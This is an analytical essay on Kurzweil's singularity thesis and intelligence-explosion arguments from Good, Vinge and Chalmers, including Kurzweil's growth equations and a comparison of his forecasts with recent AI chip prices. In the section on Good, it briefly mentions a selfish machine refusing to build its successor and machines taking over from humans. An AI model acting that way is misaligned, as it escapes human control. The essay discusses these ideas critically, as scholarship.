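# Kurzweil's singularity thesis and the intelligence explosion in the age of AI agents

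## The singularity and the intelligence explosion before Kurzweil

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made it the centre of a general theory of technological progress, and he later dated it to around 2045. The intelligence explosion is the narrower idea that machine intelligence rises quickly because machines help to design better machines. The two ideas began separately, decades before Kurzweil's essay. People who say "singularity" today may mean either one, or a third idea about the limits of prediction.

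### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The term "singularity" comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, without a date or an argument, and does not say which man chose the word. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. That meaning would suit a future nobody can extrapolate, but Ulam leaves open whether either man meant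 the technical term.

The sentence is about the pace of technology as a whole, not intelligent machines. Von Neumann also worried about this pace in *Can We Survive Technology?*, where he argued that the industrial revolution had stayed safe only as long as it had new geographical and political room to expand into.

The idea that machines would drive the explosion came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost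 many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a little more than that. Engineers could educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant development far faster than any science had ever seen, and his guess for the date was 1978.

The version that everyone quotes is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, and got from there to the explosion in a single sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the steps in between. With those added, the argument runs:

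1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to every machine after that.
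7. So, if each machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Someone who accepts that humans can build the first machine will find it hard to avoid step 5. The problem is the move from step 6 to step 7, because intelligence can keep rising without ever rising very far. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. An explosion therefore needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Much of the current dispute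 is about whether some version of the thesis holds for AI research.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence, which is useful because there is little agreement on what intelligence is. A single ability that amplifies itself would be enough. For example, systems that program better than people might write systems that program better still. The effect on any other ability, such as doing science, would depend on how closely that ability is tied to programming.

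Good saw some of the ways an intelligence explosion could go wrong. In 1962 he wrote that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The 1965 paper calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often drop that condition. The paper also opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He wrote this in a biographical note that the filmmaker James Barrat found among Good's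 papers and describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence in a 1983 magazine column. Good never used the word. Vinge made the full case ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. Vinge (1993) expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

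Good had written only about machines, apart from a fallback idea about breeding human geniuses. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent themselves. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement in hardware over the previous decades.

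Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification", and thought it would be much easier to achieve than pure AI because it starts from minds that already work. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He also thought the Internet, then still small, was progressing fastest and might reach the singularity first. He had hoped that amplification would also be safer than pure AI, but came to doubt it. One of his readers pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite, and Vinge worried that humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, while a mind built from scratch might not be. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines is closer to intelligence amplification than to Good's ideas.

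Vinge uses an analogy with evolution to explain why progress would speed up so much. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would have a similar advantage over us. But Vinge calls a human-like mind on faster hardware only "weakly superhuman" and reserves "strong superhumanity" for a different kind of mind. He asks whether a thousand years of thinking by a very fast dog would add up to any human insight. Chalmers similarly distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and notes that either could happen without the other.

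Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people suppose, the computers of 1992 might have been as much as ten billion times too weak to match a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have very powerful computers, but they would never wake up.

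### Three claims under one word

Vinge opens his paper with the acceleration of technology, moves on to machines that create more intelligent machines, and concludes that human models of the future will stop working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated these claims in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He identified three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

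Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, which let forecasters predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive.

Vinge represents the event horizon view, named after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the present. In its strong form, the claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires a mind at least as smart.

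The third school is the intelligence explosion, advocated by Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its core idea is a feedback loop in which smarter minds can make still smarter minds. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits.

The strong claims contradict one another. A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. The strong event horizon claim implies that no such forecast is possible once superhuman minds exist. Under the strong intelligence explosion claim, the forecast would be far too low, because the curve turns sharply upwards as soon as the designers think at the speed of transistors.

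None of the core claims entails another, although they are compatible and Yudkowsky thought they support each other. Moore's law held for decades while human engineers designed the chips, and companies planned years ahead by it, so technology can accelerate without machines designing their successors and without becoming unpredictable. If engineers built one machine far cleverer than any person, it might never make a successor, perhaps for the selfish reason Good gave. People could still be unable to foresee its plans, even with no loop of self-improvement and no general acceleration. In Chalmers's shrinking series, every machine builds a better one, yet progress slows almost to nothing and its end point can be predictable. Even a real explosion might leave parts of the future predictable, just as a spectator who cannot guess the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world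 chess champion in 1997, can still guess who will win.

Evidence for one claim may therefore not support the others. A century of falling computing prices supports the first claim, but does not show whether AI systems can improve AI systems.

### Agents, self-improvement and three kinds of growth

AI agents have made that last question a practical one. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next, whereas an agent works towards a goal over many steps. The agent's language model produces an instruction, such as a search or a piece of code to run, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model then produces the next instruction, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. The same model can be used in a chatbot or an agent.

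AI research suits this way of working, since so much of it consists of writing code, running it and looking at the numbers. In one experiment that Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes, researchers took questions from unpublished papers on AI and gave them to agents, without the papers. The agents had to design an experiment that could answer the question, run it and evaluate the results, and the humans who had written the papers graded the work. (The agents could build the machinery for an experiment, but did badly at noticing that an approach had failed.)

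Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build their successors, which then help to build the next ones. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from projects in which humans still do nearly all the work to projects in which they do none. He also includes loops that soon stop producing gains. By this definition, which is the most convenient one, a company can be engaged in recursive self-improvement even if no intelligence explosion is coming.

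Whether the result should be called an "explosion" depends on the shape of the growth, and three shapes are often discussed. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doublings come closer together, but the quantity stays finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the quantity would reach infinity at a particular date if the equation held throughout. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date, called the vertical asymptote.

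The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of hyperbolic growth in 1985. In his example, AI systems design faster computers and then run on them, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the design work. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The table compares this case with the two slower kinds of growth. All three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. The exponential one keeps doubling every two years, while the double exponential one doubles twice in the next two years, four times in the two years after that, and so on.

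| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 6 | 8 | 128 | no value |
| 10 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | no value |

At year 3 the two faster curves are at 3.6 and 4. Anyone with rough measurements would struggle to tell them apart, yet one of them is a year away from infinity. No physical quantity reaches infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal one. The serious claim is that a hyperbolic curve might fit the facts for a while, perhaps across an enormous range of capability, before some limit stops it. Kurzweil's thesis does not require a hyperbolic curve, because he claims that technology grows double exponentially, which only looks infinite to the people living through it.

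## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil started forecasting technology because an invention takes years to finish, and by then the parts, prices and markets around it have changed. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing, not because engineers cannot get them to work. He began to chart how fast processors, memory and communications were improving so that he could design products around the parts that would exist when the products were ready. From these charts he developed a theory about evolution in general, which he published on his website in March 2001 as *The Law of Accelerating Returns*.

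The theory and the forecast that rests on it make one long argument. At its strongest, it runs:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next stage, so the process speeds up.
2. Technology is an evolutionary process, and it carries on where biological evolution left off.
3. A single technical approach, or paradigm, grows fast and then reaches its limit, but a new paradigm takes over.
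4. So the computing power that a dollar buys will keep growing exponentially, even after engineers can no longer shrink transistors.
5. So, in the 2020s, $1,000 will buy hardware with the capacity of a human brain.
6. Scientists will learn how the brain works by scanning and modelling it, and engineers will turn what they learn into software.
7. A machine that reaches human level in this way will quickly pass it, because it will also have a computer's speed, memory and ability to copy knowledge.
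8. Humans will merge with these machines, so the civilization that follows will still be human.

Good's ultraintelligent machine leaves humans far behind, whereas Kurzweil expects humans to be part of the intelligence that surpasses today's human intelligence. He also writes that the growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

### How each stage speeds up the next

Evolution took billions of years to produce the first cells. DNA then provided a record of the designs that worked, and the basic body plans of animals appeared within tens of millions of years, in the Cambrian explosion. Brains developed even faster, and *Homo sapiens* evolved in only hundreds of thousands of years. In a talk for the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil uses the term "indirection" for this pattern, in which each new capability is used to produce the next.

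In his view, technology continues the sequence because people keep records and each generation starts from the designs of the last. Other animals use tools, but their skills do not accumulate. His best example is the computer, which was first designed with pencil, paper, screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the Edge talk, a designer chose some high-level settings and a computer worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

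Kurzweil calls what grows "order", meaning information that fits a purpose. In essays reissued in *celebrating* (2020), for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, he distinguishes order from both the amount of data and complexity. Doubling the size of a file of radiation readings adds data but no order, while a scientific theory that replaces two clumsier ones adds order and reduces complexity. The distinction is sensible, but nobody can measure how much order a technology has, so Kurzweil has to rely on indirect measures, mainly the time between historical milestones and the price of computing.

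Kurzweil plotted the time between major milestones in history. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Since he had chosen the milestones himself, he added fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events on such lists into 28 clusters, which showed the same acceleration. Using many lists removes the effect of one author's taste, but it doesn't remove biases that all the compilers may share, such as recording the recent past in more detail.

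One objection is that exponential growth always ends when a resource runs out, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil answers that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that do not run out in the same way. One is its own accumulated order, which grows as the process goes on. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which comes from mutations and changing environments in biology, and from human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computation, but calculates that civilization will not approach it in this century.

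### The five paradigms of computing

Individual technologies reach their limits, and Kurzweil's theory allows for this. Progress within a paradigm follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off as engineers exhaust the approach. Long-run exponential growth is a chain of these curves, each starting as the previous one flattens.

Kurzweil tested the idea by plotting the computing speed that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, bought in 49 well-known calculators and computers. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line curved upwards. The speed that $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every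 year by 2001.

One paradigm gives way to the next because companies put more money into possible successors as a technology nears its limit, and usually one of these already works in some small market. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By then transistors were already selling in portable radios, and computer makers switched to them. In 2001 Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow.

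The evidence for step 3 is therefore four successful handovers in one industry. Given these handovers, a flattening curve alone is not enough reason to expect growth to end, but they don't guarantee that a cheap successor will always exist, because extra money only improves the chances of finding one.

### The equations

Kurzweil put the theory into a short mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. C₁ and C₂ are constants. The model has two assumptions:

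V = C₁ · W

W = C₂ · ∫ V dt

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. In the second, knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power, since better computers help people design the next ones. Putting the first into the second gives

dW/dt = C₁ · C₂ · W

Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, and so exponentially:

W = W₀ · exp(C₁ · C₂ · t)

W₀ is the knowledge at the start. The model needs it because the essay's integral begins from zero knowledge, which would stay at zero forever. V grows at the same rate as W, which gives an ordinary Moore's law with a constant doubling time.

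The 49 machines had a shrinking doubling time, however. Kurzweil's explanation is that success attracts money. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year. So he added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate g from a starting level N₀. New knowledge now depends on how powerful each computer is and on how much computing people pay for:

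dW/dt = C₂ · N · V = C₁ · C₂ · N₀ · exp(g · t) · W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending, and therefore rises exponentially. The solution, with A as a constant, is

W = A · exp[(C₁ · C₂ · N₀ / g) · exp(g · t)]

This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil described, but the essay prints the wrong formula for it. In the printed solution, the part that depends on time is (C₃^(C₆ · t))^(C₇ · t). The two exponents multiply, giving C₃ to a power proportional to t², so the growth rate rises only linearly. If the growth rate doubles between year 10 and year 20, by year 80 it will be 8 times the year-10 rate under the printed solution, and 128 times under a double exponential whose growth rate keeps doubling every decade. Kurzweil set out the model again as differential equations, with the correct solution, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*,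 the appendix to the 2005 book.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions may not be true. Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. But the model also assumes that ideas do not get harder to find as they accumulate. It assumes exponential growth in spending too, so if spending stopped growing, the second exponential would disappear.

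The appendix also contains Kurzweil's reason for rejecting a vertical asymptote. If knowledge grows in proportion to its own square, or to any power of itself above 1, the equations reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and thinks the data fit a double exponential better. So he adds a weaker kind of feedback, based on networks. When the Internet doubles in size, its value to each user goes up, but does not double. He estimates that the total value of a network with n users grows as n · log(n), and applies the same form to knowledge:

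dW/dt = W + W · ln(W)

This also gives a double exponential, although the printed solution omits a constant factor. The choice matters because even a power of 1.01 would produce an asymptote. Finite resources rule out an infinite end point, but not a period of hyperbolic growth before then. Kurzweil debated this point in 2003 with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

### What the curve predicts

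Kurzweil obtained his dates from a curve that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines, not from the constants in the model. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, the fraction is 1.23, and 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.51. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so $1,000 buys about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The table gives the results and implied doubling times for other years.

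| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 9 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |
| 2059 | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 7 months |

To turn these numbers into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains, his round figure for humanity, come to 2 × 10²⁶. On the curve, $1,000 buys one brain's capacity around 2023 and the capacity of all human brains around 2049. One cent buys the same amounts in about 2037 and 2059. The formula reproduces all four dates to within a year or so, but for $1,000 in 2030 it gives the capacity of about 140 brains, while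 Kurzweil's essay claims about a thousand.

A second, less obvious assumption is that the figures from 2000 on count the simple operations of neural networks, which Kurzweil expected to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary calculations. He estimated the effect of this switch at about six years.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing needs is rough, but errors in it change his dates little. If a brain needs a thousand times more computing than he thought, the delay is about nine years. He gives 17 years for a factor of a million and about 24 for a billion. His 2005 appendix lowers the estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing what each region of the brain does, and gives 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. Neither figure changes the forecast much, provided computing improves as fast as he expects. An error in that rate could move the dates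 much further.

The fitted curve is also hard to reconcile with the model meant to explain it. The model makes the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending, but on the fitted curve that rate increases by a factor of only 3.4 per century, doubling about every 57 years. Taken literally, they imply that spending on computation rose by little more than 1% a year, yet the industry grew from a few wartime projects to a trillion dollars. Either each dollar of research bought less progress as the industry grew, or the upward bend in the data has some other cause.

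### Where 20,000 years of progress come from

Kurzweil blames most bad forecasts on what he calls the intuitive linear view, the habit of assuming that change will continue at its present speed. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project. In 1990, he writes, biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many thought a plan to read all of it in fifteen years was absurd. But if the reading speed doubles every year, the project finishes in its fourteenth year, with about half of the work done in the last twelve months.

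He applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole in his most quoted claim, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The calculation starts from the premise that the rate of progress doubles every decade. By 2010 progress is twice as fast as in 2000, by 2020 four times, and by 2100 it is 1,024 times as fast. If every decade counts at the speed it reaches at its end, the total is

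10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The speed rises gradually, though, and this method applies each decade's final speed to the whole decade. Adding up the progress continuously gives about 14,800 years. He uses the same shortcut to get a century of progress in the first 25 years. Counted continuously, those years contain about 67 years of progress, and the full century takes until about 2030. Under either method, ten doublings give the twenty-first century 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth.

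The premise of doubling every decade matters much more than these corrections. It is a claim about how often new paradigms arrive, and it rests on the lists of milestones and on how quickly inventions such as the printing press and the Web spread. Anyone can measure the price and speed of computing, and in Kurzweil's own formula, computing's growth rate takes far longer than a decade to double.

### From hardware to software

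A computer with the capacity of a brain would not automatically think like one. Kurzweil calls the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and describes two ways to get the software.

In the first, engineers train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. Kurzweil expected computers to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century. People could then have them read all the world's literature, and later the machines would gather knowledge on their own.

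He found the second way, copying the design of the brain, more compelling. Researchers would begin by scanning frozen brains one very thin layer at a time, preferably brains frozen just before their owners would have died anyway. By about 2030 they could send billions of nanobots, robots no larger than blood cells, through the capillaries of a living brain. The nanobots would record every connection from close by and send the data out over a wireless network. Because each region of the brain repeats the same patterns many times, engineers could work out what a region computes and write an efficient program that does the same, without reproducing every connection.

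Kurzweil could point to some early results. Lloyd Watts, an engineer, had built a working model of a large part of the human auditory system. The model had five parallel pathways and could locate and identify sounds. Researchers in San Diego had connected electronic neurons to neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as a purely biological one. The lobster experiment shows that engineers can imitate a few neurons well enough for real neurons to work with the imitations. Watts's model is better evidence for step 6 because it reproduces a function, but hearing was already one of the best understood brain functions.

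Kurzweil also argues that the brain's design cannot be hopelessly complicated, because it has to fit into the genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, many of them repeated, and *celebrating* estimates that ordinary compression reduces it to about 23 million. Kurzweil adds that a developed brain contains far more information, acquired partly through random wiring and partly from experience. The argument does limit how long the genome's instructions for building a brain can be. But short instructions can be very hard to reconstruct from what they produce, and these work only inside living cells that carry them out.

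By 2005, scientists had modeled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Kurzweil expected them to understand all of them within two decades. He also expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a computer that could pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, judges exchange written messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

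### Passing humans and merging with machines

Kurzweil thinks that a machine could not stay at human level for long. People have to learn French one at a time, but once a single computer has learned it, any number of others can copy the result. His own company spent years training one research computer to recognize speech, and customers could then load the trained program in seconds. Electronic circuits were already about ten million times faster than the connections between neurons. So a machine that matched people in recognizing patterns and using language would exceed them overall, even if nobody had discovered a better way of thinking.

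Such machines could also read and change their own designs, and each improved version could make the next improvement sooner. This is the feedback loop that starts the explosion in Good's argument. Kurzweil argues instead that progress has been accelerating since the origin of life, and that the loop keeps it accelerating once it becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. Progress can therefore follow a smooth curve, with no sudden jump when superhuman machines arrive.

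The merger is meant to let people keep up. Kurzweil describes nanobots that settle next to neurons throughout the brain, communicate with them and with one another, and create new connections. A human brain has about a hundred trillion connections, and the nanobots could multiply that by a million or more. The biological thinking of the whole species stays at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, while the artificial part doubles at least once a year. After a few decades, even people who began with a small implant would do most of their thinking outside their neurons.

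Kurzweil thinks nobody has to plan this. Companies build slightly smarter products because customers pay for them, and thousands of these small improvements add up to large changes. When his speech recognition company released a new version, the previous one sold for about a quarter of the price, and the one before that was worthless. He writes that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop the process.

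Competition explains why companies would sell brain implants, but it does not show that the result would still be human. Kurzweil uses two different ideas of a merger. In one, living people add artificial parts to their brains. In the other, machines count as human because human civilization produced them, so "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". Under the second meaning, step 8 is true almost by definition. It would hold even if no living person ever received an implant, so it cannot reassure anyone who worries about being left behind. Kurzweil tells people who refuse enhancement that superhuman intelligences will be their devoted servants, and that looking after them will take only a trivial share of those intelligences' capacity. His main reason is that he expects the new minds to respect their biological origins.

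Accepting the implants also raises a problem of personal identity. Kurzweil imagines someone scanning his brain while he sleeps and building an exact copy. He would not agree to let them destroy the original afterwards, so the copy is not him. He then imagines surgeons replacing his neurons with artificial ones, a few at a time. He feels like the same person after every operation, yet at the end only an artificial Ray exists, just as if someone had copied him and destroyed the original. But the atoms in an ordinary body are always being replaced too, and nobody thinks this kills anyone. Kurzweil leaves the puzzle unsolved. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider concludes that after enough changes the person who remains may be someone else, so people who enhance themselves might unknowingly end their lives.

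### What changed between 2001 and 2026

*The Singularity Is Near* places the argument within a history of the universe in six epochs. Information first exists in atoms, then in DNA, then in brains, and then in technology. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch, when human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, the combined intelligence spreads through the universe.

Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045 when answering questions about his 2005 book; his 2001 essay had given no year. He called the merger "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when artificial intelligence redesigns itself too quickly for unenhanced humans to follow. He predicted that the intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

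The billion seems to come from the appendix, which puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year, or a billion times $1,000. So once $1,000 buys the capacity of all human brains, a year's spending buys a billion times that capacity. The fitted formula puts this in 2049, and it would happen in 2045 only if annual spending had grown about fortyfold by then. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, objects in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that nothing in particular has to happen when hardware passes this level. The changes that Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s already look disruptive enough to count as a singularity.

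In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the epochs, the merger and both dates. He also repeated that "singularity" is a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend the change and does not mean infinite growth. But he changed several of the supporting claims.

The law became simpler. In 2001 Kurzweil applied it to every evolutionary process and argued that the growth of computing was itself speeding up. In 2024 he stated it for information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He now gave a doubling time of about sixteen months, where the 2001 formula had predicted eleven by 2023. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, which is consistent with doubling every sixteen months. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, an American radio programme, he called the long-run trend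 "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". The 2001 argument had relied on that line curving upward. Most of Kurzweil's predictions need only exponential growth, but his 2024 account no longer includes the second exponential or the model that explained it.

His expected route to the software changed too. In an earlier interview, Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said that scientists would finish reverse-engineering the brain by 2029. In the 2024 book, he credits the recent breakthroughs to better algorithms and large amounts of data. He still connects them with neuroscience, saying that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, re-creates the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that supports abstract thought. But engineers did not develop deep learning by scanning and copying a brain. Language models that learn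 from enormous collections of text look more like the first route in the 2001 essay, which he had found less compelling.

Kurzweil now expects people to merge with machines through the cloud, by connecting the neocortex to artificial neurons in remote computers during the 2030s. He predicts that the artificial part will at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and that by 2045 it will have extended people's minds "many millions-fold".

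Kurzweil has kept 2029 as the date of his forecast but made the milestone more demanding. He first made the forecast in 1999, about the Turing test, and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under stricter rules than usual. In 2026, on the Moonshots podcast, he defined the milestone as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, with expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. The Turing test only requires a machine to match an ordinary person, according to the summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*. After decades as the optimist, Kurzweil had become one of the more cautious forecasters. When the entrepreneur Elon Musk predicted AGI for 2026, Kurzweil replied, as TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him, that "we really won't be convinced in 2026".

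The forecast for 2045 has moved in the opposite direction. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he expected people to multiply their effective intelligence a billion times by merging with AI. The 2024 book reduced this to millions, and the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of the 2026 podcast gives a factor of 1,000. None of these numbers is a measurement, and the podcast figure may be imprecise. Still, the 2024 book expected roughly a thousandfold gain in the 2030s, and at one doubling every sixteen months, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain would take about thirteen years.

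When Fortune asked Kurzweil in November 2026 whether people can merge their brains with AI, he answered that humans have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". By that standard, the merger has begun without implants. He has not given up on a physical connection, though, since he now advises Subsense, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces.

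## How accelerating returns have held up

Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives the computing power that $1,000 should buy in each year, so readers can compare it with actual computer prices since then. For 2026 it gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, which by his estimate is the capacity of about five human brains.

### The price of computing

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combined sales and prices for 24 kinds of AI chip. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on these chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. This measure is the number of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Neural networks can use low-precision numbers, which take up fewer bits, so a chip can process more of them in the same time. Dividing by the number of bits gives a count of calculations, like Kurzweil's.

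| Bits per number | Calculations per second for $1,000, end of 2025 | Shortfall against the formula | Year in which the formula gives this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 1,300 times | 2016 |
| 8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 600 times | 2017 |
| 4 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 300 times | 2018 |

At 8 bits, a common choice for running AI models, the hardware is more than eight years behind. Adjusting for inflation would cut the shortfall to a factor of roughly 350, because a dollar bought almost twice as much in 2001 as in 2025. But Epoch AI counts only the chip's price and peak speed, whereas Kurzweil's list consisted of whole computers, so a like-for-like comparison would favour him less. The shortfall would also be larger on the measure in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses 32-bit numbers to keep old and new chips comparable.

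A bigger uncertainty is what counts as a calculation, because Kurzweil's formula assumes that the simple operations of neural networks cost a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. If the operations in the table are ordinary ones, this discount applies in full, and the 8-bit shortfall shrinks from a factor of 600 to a factor of 6. However, AI chips are cheap per operation largely because engineers designed them for neural networks, so their price already reflects most of the discount. Kurzweil expected the largest savings to come from partly analogue circuits that work like the brain's, but AI companies still use digital chips.

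According to the essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own later data show a shortfall of a factor of about 100 for 2023. Epoch AI's figures put it at about 160 at 8 bits in early 2023, and the gap nearly quadrupled in three years.

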